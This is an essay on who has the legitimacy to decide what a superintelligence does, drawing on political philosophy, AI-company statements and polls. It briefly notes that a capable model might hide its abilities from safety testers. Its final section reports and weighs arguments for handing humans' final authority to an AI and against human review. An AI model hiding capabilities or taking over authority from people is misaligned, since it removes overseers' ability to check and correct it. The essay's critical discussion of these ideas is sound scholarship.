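# Who Should Decide What a Superintelligence Does to a World Everyone Shares

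## What is there to decide, and what makes a decision legitimate?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans and human institutions at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built one, but the companies with the strongest AI systems now plan for it openly. OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) called for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". Who "we" are is a political question. Philosophers have long asked a version of it, mostly about states: who has the right to make a decision that affects many people who want different things? A superintelligence would raise this question again, because some of its actions could change conditions that everyone shares, such as the climate, the economy or the balance of power between countries.

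### One climate for everyone

Suppose an AI can set a region's temperature and rainfall. Farmers grow grain on a dry inland plain, a river valley floods in wet years, and older people in the coastal city suffer in hot summers. More rain would fill the farmers' reservoirs but flood the valley's houses. Cooler summers would help the city but shorten the growing season on the plain. Any setting would leave some people better off and others worse off. Leaving the weather alone would also be a choice, since the AI's operators could have changed it.

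The region's climate is a shared environment because many people live under the same conditions, so a change affects all of them and nobody can opt out. A family that has never heard of the AI gets the same rain as the engineer who runs it. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the AI's action affects, whether or not they own or use the AI.

Choosing a product is different because people who disagree about the best phone can buy different phones without harming anyone. A dissatisfied customer can also stop paying, which gives the seller a reason to listen. The valley's residents have no payment to withhold. They could move away to escape someone else's decision, but losing a home is a serious loss, and if an AI set the climate of the whole planet, there would be nowhere to go.

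Technology companies have already made choices that come close to this. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes how Apple and Google handled phone apps for tracing COVID-19 contacts. A central database of contacts would have helped health workers trace infections but reduced privacy. The apps worked properly on the two companies' phones only through a protocol the companies had designed, and they chose a decentralised one that could not feed into manual tracing. Leaving aside whether they chose well, Lazar objects that two companies made the decision for everyone, when public health authorities in democracies had a much better claim to make it.

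Lazar also explains why effects that look small can amount to great power. Someone who could shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a percent would have almost no power over any one voter, yet could decide an evenly divided election. An AI that made the region slightly wetter might change little for most households but still determine which farms survive.

### Building, goals and actions

"Deciding what AI does" involves at least three decisions, though people often talk about it as one: whether to build or use the AI, what goals and limits to give it, and which particular actions it takes. In the region, somebody has to decide whether a weather-setting machine should exist. If it should, somebody has to decide whether it should aim for the largest harvest or the fewest deaths from heat, and whether it may ever flood a village. Somebody, or the machine, then has to decide whether it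 rains on the plain next Tuesday.

AI companies now largely decide what to build and when. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks on its own initiative. A small number of people at the centre also set the goals and limits, as Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe of AI development generally in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. People give AI agents instructions, but the agents pick many of the steps. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes a weekend in which OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in a cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face, after employees had decided how to test and supervise them.

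Having a say in one of these decisions does not give anyone a say in the others. The region could hold a carefully run referendum on the rainfall target even if most residents would have preferred that nobody build the machine. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that the most important question about very powerful AI is on what basis the labs consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue it.

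OpenAI's statements have addressed different decisions. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed that people around the world should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, a decision about goals and limits, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Its November 2026 post concerns what to build, and leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify who would check that labs obey the limits.

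The decisions also constrain one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that how engineers build an AI can limit which values they can give it. Gabriel's example is reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Such a system suits a moral theory based on maximising something, such as total happiness. It may be much harder to give it a firm rule about what it must never do to anyone. If that is right, engineers who choose this method for the weather AI have already made "maximise the harvest" easier to build in than "never flood a village".

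Bachmann and colleagues find similar choices throughout the process, including which data developers collect and what they count as success. If the training data covered harvests in detail but barely recorded fishing catches, people who fish would lose influence even though nobody had voted for that.

### The right to decide

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision for others. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) trace the topic to the question of why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. Three other things are easily mistaken for an answer to that question.

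A good outcome does not make a decision legitimate. If an AI's owner picks a climate without asking anybody and it turns out well, residents can enjoy the weather and still object that the owner had no business choosing it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that even when the powerful act wisely, they threaten other people's equality and ability to govern themselves unless they also hold power legitimately and with proper authority. He therefore asks what power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. The owner's choice of climate serves a good purpose, but the owner is the wrong person to make it.

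Legal permission is no substitute either. Legislators write laws for the technologies they know about, so the first person to set a region's weather might break no law. That gap in the law wouldn't oblige the valley to accept the floods.

Popularity is harder to separate from legitimacy, partly because many writers use "legitimacy" to mean popularity. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it believed in its authority. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) follows this usage, defining legitimacy as a widespread belief that the powerful are acting rightfully. Without that belief, a ruler has to rely on surveillance and threats. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly ties public recognition to whether governance appears reasoned, authored and answerable, but a company with good publicity could create that appearance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's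 *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the belief from the normative question of whether anything justifies the power. People who ask who should decide are asking the normative question.

### Consent, results and procedure

Philosophers disagree about where the right to decide comes from. John Locke argued that it comes from consent, since nobody comes under another's political power except by agreeing to it. In the region, this would mean that every resident signs a contract letting the operators set the weather for ten years. Nobody who signed could complain of having had no say. David Hume objected that real states almost always began in violence, and that consent on this scale is not feasible. Some followers of Locke reply that people consent tacitly by staying where they are, but staying is weak evidence of consent when the alternative is to abandon one's home. And if every resident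 must sign, a single refusal stops the project, however much the others need the rain.

Immanuel Kant avoided this problem by asking whether everyone *could* have consented to a law. That removes the veto, but the philosopher John Simmons objects that it addresses a different question. Showing that an arrangement deserves consent defends the arrangement, but it does not show that anybody has given the operators a right to impose it.

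Another tradition judges legitimacy by results. For Jeremy Bentham, a law was legitimate if it contributed to the happiness of the citizens. Joseph Raz offered a subtler version, in which someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement. A captain who wants to avoid the rocks, for example, does better to follow a harbour pilot who knows where they are. The weather AI's operators might make the same case for their own authority. But the captain and the pilot share a goal, while the people of the plain and the valley want different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that views like Bentham's offer nothing to the people who lose by the calculation. A rise in total happiness, for example, gives a flooded household no reason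 to accept the decision.

People who base legitimacy on fair procedure can tell that household that, if each resident had one vote and a majority chose more rain, the valley lost in a process that counted its people as equals. In the pure form of this view, a fair procedure makes its outcome legitimate, whatever that outcome is. Its defenders argue that people will always disagree about which outcomes are good, so they can share only a fair way of settling the disagreement.

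David Estlund pointed out that flipping a coin is also fair, so if fairness were all that mattered, the region could flip one and save the cost of a referendum. Thomas Christiano answers that democracy is fair in a special way, because it publicly treats people as equals. That seems right as far as it goes, since a coin flip gives everyone the same chance but its result doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

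### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel applies this line of thought to AI, and doubts that the makers of a powerful AI could work out which moral theory is true and build that in, since every major theory either has implications that almost nobody accepts or leaves too much open. More importantly, finding the true theory would not be enough. Following Rawls, Gabriel observes that people who reason carefully and in good faith still reach different views about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Some people on the plain may sincerely believe that a region should do whatever benefits most of its members, while some in the valley may believe just as sincerely that nobody may ruin one family's home for another's gain. An AI built on either doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it. With a powerful technology, this could become domination,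 meaning that people live under a power that could interfere with them at will, even if it never does.

So Gabriel changes the task. The aim is to find principles that people can regard as fairly chosen while they go on disagreeing about morality. Gabriel discusses several ways to look for them:

- People may already support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with human rights. A right to physical safety would forbid drowning the valley, though it would not help in choosing between two safe levels of rainfall.
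- People could ask what they would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", Rawls's thought experiment in which nobody knows their own place in society. Not knowing whether they lived on the plain or in the valley, they would probably insist on safety, and perhaps on the greatest benefit for those worst off.
- People could discuss the principles and vote on them. Gabriel thinks a vote can add something that a sound argument lacks, because people have then actually endorsed the result, and that AI operating on a national or international scale may need such endorsement.

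Giving each community an AI with its own values would avoid much of this, but Gabriel expects advanced AI to be hard to divide up, as the internet has been. Even with separate AIs, communities in the same region could not each choose their own rainfall.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain that the fair process, a democratic one, is meant to fill a gap in justification. If we knew for certain which rules an AI ought to follow, that knowledge would justify them, but we don't. They are not sure that the process succeeds. Among other things, its defenders must show that an AI's values can coerce people. This is debatable for a chatbot, since users can stop using it, but the case is much stronger for an AI that controls the rain.

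People also disagree about whether AI companies already have a process of this kind. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude that none of the leading methods of giving AI values, such as training on people's ratings of its answers or on a written list of principles, provides political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree. Steingrüber and Baum think this criticism is misdirected, because these are methods for putting values into a machine, and either experts or the public could choose the values. Even if they are right, a company's use of these methods doesn't show that anyone chose the values fairly.

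Gabriel's proposal starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, so it is not morally neutral. Someone who believes in a natural ruling class will not find its procedures fair. Its main advantage is that people need to agree on much less than a complete moral theory.

### When a fair procedure chooses something terrible

The hardest objection is that a fair procedure can produce a terrible outcome. Suppose the region votes honestly, after full discussion, and a large majority chooses to send the valley's rain to the plain permanently. The wells dry up and the villages die. If only procedure counts, the decision was legitimate. Gabriel recognizes this danger, noting that people in the past accepted grave injustices as normal and that we may be making similar errors.

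Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual basis for hoping that large numbers of voters will protect us from such errors, supports that hope only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If voters judge independently on a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the 101 get it right about 2% of the time, so a bigger electorate makes things worse where a moral error is widespread. Steingrüber and Baum add that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions, and that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit.

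Defenders of pure procedure can reply that a legitimate decision may still be unjust. Most people accept this about ordinary laws. A parliament can have the right to pass a bad law, and opponents can then campaign to repeal it. This is much less comforting when the wells are dry and the villages are gone, because repeal would come too late to undo the harm.

A better reply is to limit what the procedure may decide. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel asks that AI systems with an important public role support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, as well as meet a standard of public justification. The region might rule out in advance any setting that leaves a community without drinking water, and vote on the rest. People who disagree about the ideal summer could well agree on that limit. Somebody still has to choose the limits. Bachmann and colleagues face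 the same problem when they ask how much weight each group's preferences should carry, and they want such questions answered democratically too. A vote on the limits could also produce a terrible choice, but a region that sets them before anyone knows who will need them has less reason to choose cruel ones.

Some philosophers go further and ask whether a government might legitimately bypass democracy when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence is strong and the democratic process is failing. Fabienne Peter holds that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, and cites a government's failure to protect its people from climate change as a reason. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter also argues that knowledge is often not enough to settle a political decision. Even if the weather AI's operators proved that the plain would run out of water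 within ten years, someone would still have to decide whether to flood the valley, close some of the farms, or pay the farmers to move.

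## May a company or a government decide for everyone?

Executives at a few companies now make many of the decisions that could lead to a superintelligence. In November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Altman runs OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. He had just said that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Congress had not required commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

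Being unelected doesn't by itself disqualify anyone, since nobody elects surgeons or aircraft designers. Bolt (2026) took this view a year after the interview in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, under a headline about why it was OK that no one had elected Amodei.

### The case for letting the builders decide

Companies normally decide what to do with the things they own. Anthropic and OpenAI paid for their computers and engineers, and a company doesn't need a public vote to release a new spreadsheet program. But ownership has never included a right to do anything to the neighbours. A farmer on the plain may dig a pond on her own land, but owning the digger doesn't entitle her to drain the valley's river. Likewise, owning a weather-setting AI wouldn't entitle its owners to decide how much rain the region gets.

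The builders also know more about their systems than anyone else. Amodei writes, in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that AI companies "have the greatest expertise on how to use those models". He says this in a passage that calls the companies themselves a tier of risk, partly because some of them are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. Their expertise is a good reason to give them a large part in judging whether a system is safe, but it is a poor guide to how much danger other people should accept and what they should get in return.

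Another argument for deciding without asking everyone is that political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that countries typically take years or decades to agree on good international rules, and that governments in a hurry may write bad ones. If a decision can't wait for the legislature, somebody else has to make it. But the companies help to set the pace, so they can't use the urgency as an excuse for not asking. Amodei seems to accept some of this, since in September 2026 he called for ways to slow AI progress deliberately.

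Many developers add that if they stopped, somebody worse would carry on. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes how this reasoning has worked so far. The founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. Each new company gave the others one more rival. Häggström replies that explaining a behaviour doesn't excuse it. He likens the companies to players who always betray their partner in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The developers' argument is strongest when the alternative is a more reckless builder, but even then it supports an agreement among rivals at least as well as it supports racing them.

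The last part of the case is the historical fact that nobody held a vote on the printing press, electricity or the internet. But most such inventions spread slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, as they did when they added seat belts to cars. The first nuclear test is a closer precedent. Häggström recounts that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a detonation might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the danger and judged it very unlikely, though they wanted further work on it. The project tested the bomb in July 1945 with some doubt remaining. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but hardly anyone would recommend the project's procedure as a model.

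### What the critics want a vote on

In November 2026, Amodei replied to a report about Anthropic's attitude to human control by saying that his essays constantly call for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, answers that any such process would start with whether to build the technology at all. By that standard, the companies have offered very little. Lovely describes how Anthropic and a nonprofit invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for Anthropic's AI, Claude, but did not ask them whether Claude should exist. Lovely calls such exercises little more than market research, because the company decides whether and how to use the answers.

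Lovely also predicts that the public would never vote for machines designed to replace human labour, but the complaint about legitimacy doesn't depend on that prediction. If Amodei decided for everyone, he did so without authority, whether or not most people would have agreed with him.

A defender of the companies could fairly ask why this technology needs a vote when so many others did not. Ownership and expertise are adequate grounds for most business decisions, and it would be absurd to require every inventor to consult the public first. The critics need to show how superintelligence differs, and their best answer is the danger it poses to people who have no part in the project.

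### The mandate of a government

An elected government has a much better claim to decide for everyone than a company does. Its voters chose it by a procedure that counted them as equals, and they can remove it at the next election, which an autocratic government can't say even to its own people. One could argue that an election therefore entitles a president or a parliament to approve a superintelligence on everyone's behalf.

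Probably no government has such a mandate today. Voters choose between bundles of policies, and AI is a small part of each bundle. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters found that they trusted neither party to handle AI adequately (The Washington Times, 2026). A government elected on taxes and immigration has the legal power to decide about AI, but its voters can hardly be said to have told it to risk their lives. Häggström thinks a real mandate would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and he saw neither in 2025.

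A government's mandate also comes only from its own citizens. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote for a superintelligence would leave out about 96% of those who would live with the result. Governments affect foreigners all the time. When a large country raises its interest rates, borrowers elsewhere pay more, and we don't usually think they were entitled to vote. But other countries can adapt to higher interest rates, and nobody could adapt to extinction or to one state's permanent military dominance.

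Amodei raised a related worry in a September 2026 CBS interview, which Lovely quotes. Asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he said he would give it to the "right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He then backed away from handing anything over and spoke of joint oversight, which he expected to take years. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If Amodei is right about both, the companies will have made the most important decisions before any joint body, based on a treaty or something looser, exists to make them.

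### Risking other people's lives

Häggström opens his paper by asking you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and you would have the chance to do so because the driver asked first.

He compares this with Altman's choice in August 2025 about whether to release the model GPT-5. Nobody could reliably estimate the chance of catastrophe. The benefits might be far greater than five minutes, but the possible losses included eight billion lives, and Altman had asked almost none of those people for permission. No such disaster followed the release, but that doesn't refute the comparison, because a driver who takes a 1% risk usually gets across.

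The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Building a superintelligence puts everyone alive at some risk of grave harm, including death.
2. Very few of these people have agreed to bear the risk.
3. Anyone who imposes a grave risk on others needs their consent or, where it is impossible to ask each of them, a public justification that they have a real chance to reject.
4. The companies have neither, so they may not go ahead on their own authority.

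People who think that superintelligence is impossible, or obviously safe, will reject the first step of the argument. Häggström puts the current risk of extinction in double-digit percentages, and Amodei has given a range of 10 to 25%, but the argument holds at much lower probabilities, provided the risk is more than trivial. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a fatal probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is far less than the risk of crossing a street. At one in a million, the expected toll among eight billion people is 8,000 deaths. He takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known puzzles in decision theory.

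How much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of advanced AI is partly a matter of values. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest probability a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2% because other dangers threaten humanity too and AI might save us from them. Somebody else with the same evidence might say 0.01%. When one executive decides, that executive's limit applies to everybody. It would also be easy to misuse the limit by applying it to each new model separately. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

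A public justification would have to include evidence that the risk is small. Häggström thinks the burden of proof lies with the developers and that they can't yet meet it. Their main evidence comes from testing models before release. But no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will face, a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

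### Vetoes, users and the cost of waiting

Taken literally, a duty to obtain consent would let one person block almost any project, such as an airport or a power station. Häggström accepts this, writing that if everyone had a veto, the technological progress that created so much wealth would have stopped. He also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that anything weaker than a veto shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. So Häggström gives up the medical model, in which a patient can refuse an operation, and asks for collective consent through democratic elections.

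This is a large concession, because a citizen who loses the vote has to bear the risk anyway. He can no longer claim that nobody may endanger a person who refuses, only that nobody may do so without a fair public decision. That is still an objection to the companies, which have obtained neither individual nor collective consent.

Widespread use of AI doesn't show that people have consented to let a company or a government decide for everyone, because somebody who opens a chatbot has agreed at most to use that chatbot. Many people use AI because their employer or their competitors do, like the resident who stays in the valley because leaving would mean losing a home. Nor does using AI imply approval. In a June and July survey of 1,320 Americans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who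 didn't use it. Users also can't consent on behalf of people who have never used AI.

The most serious objection is that waiting also kills people, because those who die during a delay miss technology that might have saved them. Amodei has said that AI could help to cure most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. Bostrom and colleagues list quick progress among the aims of good policy and suggest that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that frees people from ageing.

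About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million preventable deaths, or 0.75% of the eight billion people alive. So if the year's work on safety cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, waiting would save lives on average, even without counting future generations. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, so the objection is still a reason against delaying indefinitely or for trivial gains in safety.

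The lives that moving quickly might save are a stronger reason for haste than for letting a company choose. A patient with a year to live has much more to gain from haste than a healthy child does, and Bostrom and colleagues recognise that people who care a great deal about their own survival may judge a path by whether it is fast enough to save them. The company doesn't know how many people would accept the risk, and it profits from assuming that they would.

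### When one optimist is enough

Even if every developer were careful and wanted the best for humanity, it would be dangerous to let each of them decide alone. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for all of them, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, and that person is often the one who has made a mistake.

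If ten laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project as good, the chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If any one of them may go ahead alone, the project therefore happens about 65% of the time. If six must agree, the project happens only when at least six make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800.

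Real laboratories don't judge independently. They read the same research, use similar tests and have similar financial reasons to think well of their own products. If their errors were perfectly correlated, all ten would be wrong together 10% of the time, and it would make no difference how many had to agree. A case in between is more realistic. Say that half the time all ten share a single judgement, right or wrong, and half the time they judge separately:

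| Who must approve the harmful project | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| Six of ten | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |

Requiring six approvals still helps in the middle column, but the chance of disaster is more than 300 times as high as it was with independent errors. Adding an eleventh laboratory whose staff think the same way would do little to reduce that chance. Bringing in people with different information and different things to lose would help more.

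The curse is an argument against acting alone, but it doesn't support giving everyone a veto, because each additional approval required makes it more likely that a good project will be blocked. Suppose a project is good and each of ten laboratories independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If all ten must agree, the project will be approved only 35% of the time. If six must agree, it will be approved 99.8% of the time.

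The argument about rivals is partly right. With the same numbers, if one laboratory promised never to act alone and the other nine carried on as before, the chance that the harmful project went ahead would drop only from 65% to 61%. A rule that binds all ten would achieve far more, so a company that believes its rivals are reckless has a strong reason to want one. But an agreement among laboratories would still leave out everyone who doesn't work in one, and they bear the risk too.

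### Shared risk and shared benefit

Bostrom and colleagues ask what the people outside are owed. They try to answer without choosing between political ideologies. Whatever someone thinks about equality or economic growth today, they ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift that view. They group the results under four headings:

- **Efficiency** includes safe and timely progress, as little chaos as possible, and drastic stabilising measures if the world would otherwise fail catastrophically to coordinate.
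- **Allocation** concerns who gets the wealth and power.
- **Population** concerns the creation and treatment of digital minds.
- **Process** concerns how to make decisions when events are unfamiliar, technical and fast.

They argue for sharing the benefits of superintelligence as a matter of allocation. A little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if it goes well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could compensate them for the harm, as with extinction.

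Sharing might also be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give every person $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. They estimate that world output would have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level. That is only about six doublings, and they think advanced AI could make doublings come much faster. Someone who cares only slightly about strangers could then afford to make them all comfortable. They argue that the most important thing in such a world is that the people in control give at least something.

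This is a good argument about money, but compensating people is different from getting their permission. Even if the taxi driver promised each passenger a thousand euros after a successful jump, the driver would wrong them by jumping if they refused. The girl also gets her share only if things go well. Bostrom and colleagues come closer to the question of who decides when they discuss power. They say most people would much rather be certain of running their own life than take a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. Since nobody yet knows who will control a superintelligence, most people have reason to want power spread widely enough for individuals to keep a decent degree of control over their own lives.

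### The demand for public buy-in

In October 2025 a large group of people asked for the public to have a part in the decision. Their Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names among the supporters the AI pioneer Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, who otherwise hold very different views. The Statement later had 71,390 signatures, according to its website.

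The signatories ask for both conditions, so scientists could not lift the ban by themselves, however sure they were that the system was safe. This matches the distinction between a good decision and a legitimate one. But the Statement is very short, and it does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would measure it.

Opinion polls are the obvious way to measure what the public wants, and those from 2026 mostly give similar results. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered US voters that the communications firm Bryson Gillette carried out in late September. In that survey, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of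 all respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up from 65% of 1,330 people in February and March.

Opinion about AI in general is less uniform. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found mixed views among US adults about its implications. This doesn't contradict the other surveys, because someone can welcome ordinary AI and still oppose superintelligence.

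The most informative poll is one that varied the choices. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), researchers questioned 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June, through online panels that people had chosen to join. Presented with the statement that a company must show it can control smarter-than-human AI before building it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, so the questions that forced a choice are probably better evidence:

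- Between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation.
- Between the same ban and mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% the standards.
- Between mandatory standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% no regulation.

These answers fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Yet support for the ban was three times as high in one question as in the other. A government could therefore show strong public support for a ban, or strong public rejection of one, by choosing which alternative to offer alongside it.

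### Why a poll is not consent

Even a perfect poll would not give anyone permission to build superintelligent AI. Someone who consents to an operation knows roughly what the surgeon will do and can stop it by saying no. The voters in these surveys answered questions about a whole class of possible machines, without seeing a safety case for any particular system or being told that their answers would authorise anything. Nor could they stop anything by saying no, since 58% opposed building superintelligent AI and no company had to change its plans. If 90% had been in favour, the other 10% and everyone outside the United States would still not have consented.

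A public decision can bind people who voted against it because they know the rules in advance, they have a chance to persuade the others, and somebody has to answer for the result. A polling firm offers none of this to the people it doesn't survey. Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question before answering it, can at least make the answers better informed.

Polls are still useful for checking claims that companies and governments make on the public's behalf. An executive who says people have tacitly accepted the race to superintelligence has to explain why most American voters, when asked, say they oppose it.

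## Should the superintelligence itself decide?

Companies and governments have a weak claim to decide for everyone, partly because they have their own interests and know too little. A superintelligence might have neither problem. Some people building AI therefore expect a handover, in which humans deliberately give an AI final authority over matters that humans now decide, and some of them would welcome it.

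### Why refusing might cost lives

During a storm, someone has to decide when to open the gates of a dam above the valley and how much water to release. Suppose floods kill about 100 people a decade when engineers decide, and an AI has run similar dams for many years with a tenth as many deaths. An official who keeps the engineers in charge is in effect accepting about 90 extra deaths a decade, and she would probably struggle to defend that to the families.

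Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, describes similar reasoning among AI developers. These developers think that refusing to give an AI control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once it can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

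A human who checks the AI's decisions may do more harm than good. Suppose the AI decides correctly 99% of the time, and a reviewer judges those decisions correctly 80% of the time. Out of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer would stop 80 of the 100 bad ones but also 1,980 of the 9,900 good ones, or about 25 good decisions for every bad one. If the AI improved to 99.9%, the reviewer would stop about 250 good decisions for every bad one.

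The writer Scott Alexander goes furthest, in an essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026). If we had built a godlike AI and were satisfied that its goals fully matched human values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and he suggests telling it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Other versions are more modest. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists five, including "God" and "Night Watchman", the term in political theory for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud.

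This argument is serious and doesn't depend on contempt for democracy. But it tends to exaggerate what a handover would add, because people who refuse one can still take the AI's advice. If the engineers followed that advice nine times in ten, floods might kill 19 people a decade. The advice would have saved 81 lives, and giving the AI final authority would save another nine. Those nine lives matter, but losing nine to keep human control is much less bad than losing 90.

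The reviewer also looks better when we consider how serious each mistake is. If blocking a good decision causes an hour's delay while a bad one could flood the valley, blocking 250 good decisions may be worth it to stop one disaster.

### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball despises it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who hold it had overestimated how fast AI would displace workers, since anyone who had known five or ten years ago what today's systems can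 do would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He also conceded that if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people, society might have to abandon many basic principles of liberalism. Ball published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stressing that the views were his own.

Teslo had heard much the same from people building AI in San Francisco. One of them expected an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying, which was his greatest fear. Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

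On November 25 Mills reported, partly from unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. A slide from several years earlier had described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills also quoted Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many other cases, even if they decided worse.

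Amodei rejected the report the same day, but Axios stood by it. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government over to AI but often favours automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because this would save many lives. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) adds that Amodei compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, saying that faster decisions don't justify giving up self-determination. Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products as everyone else.

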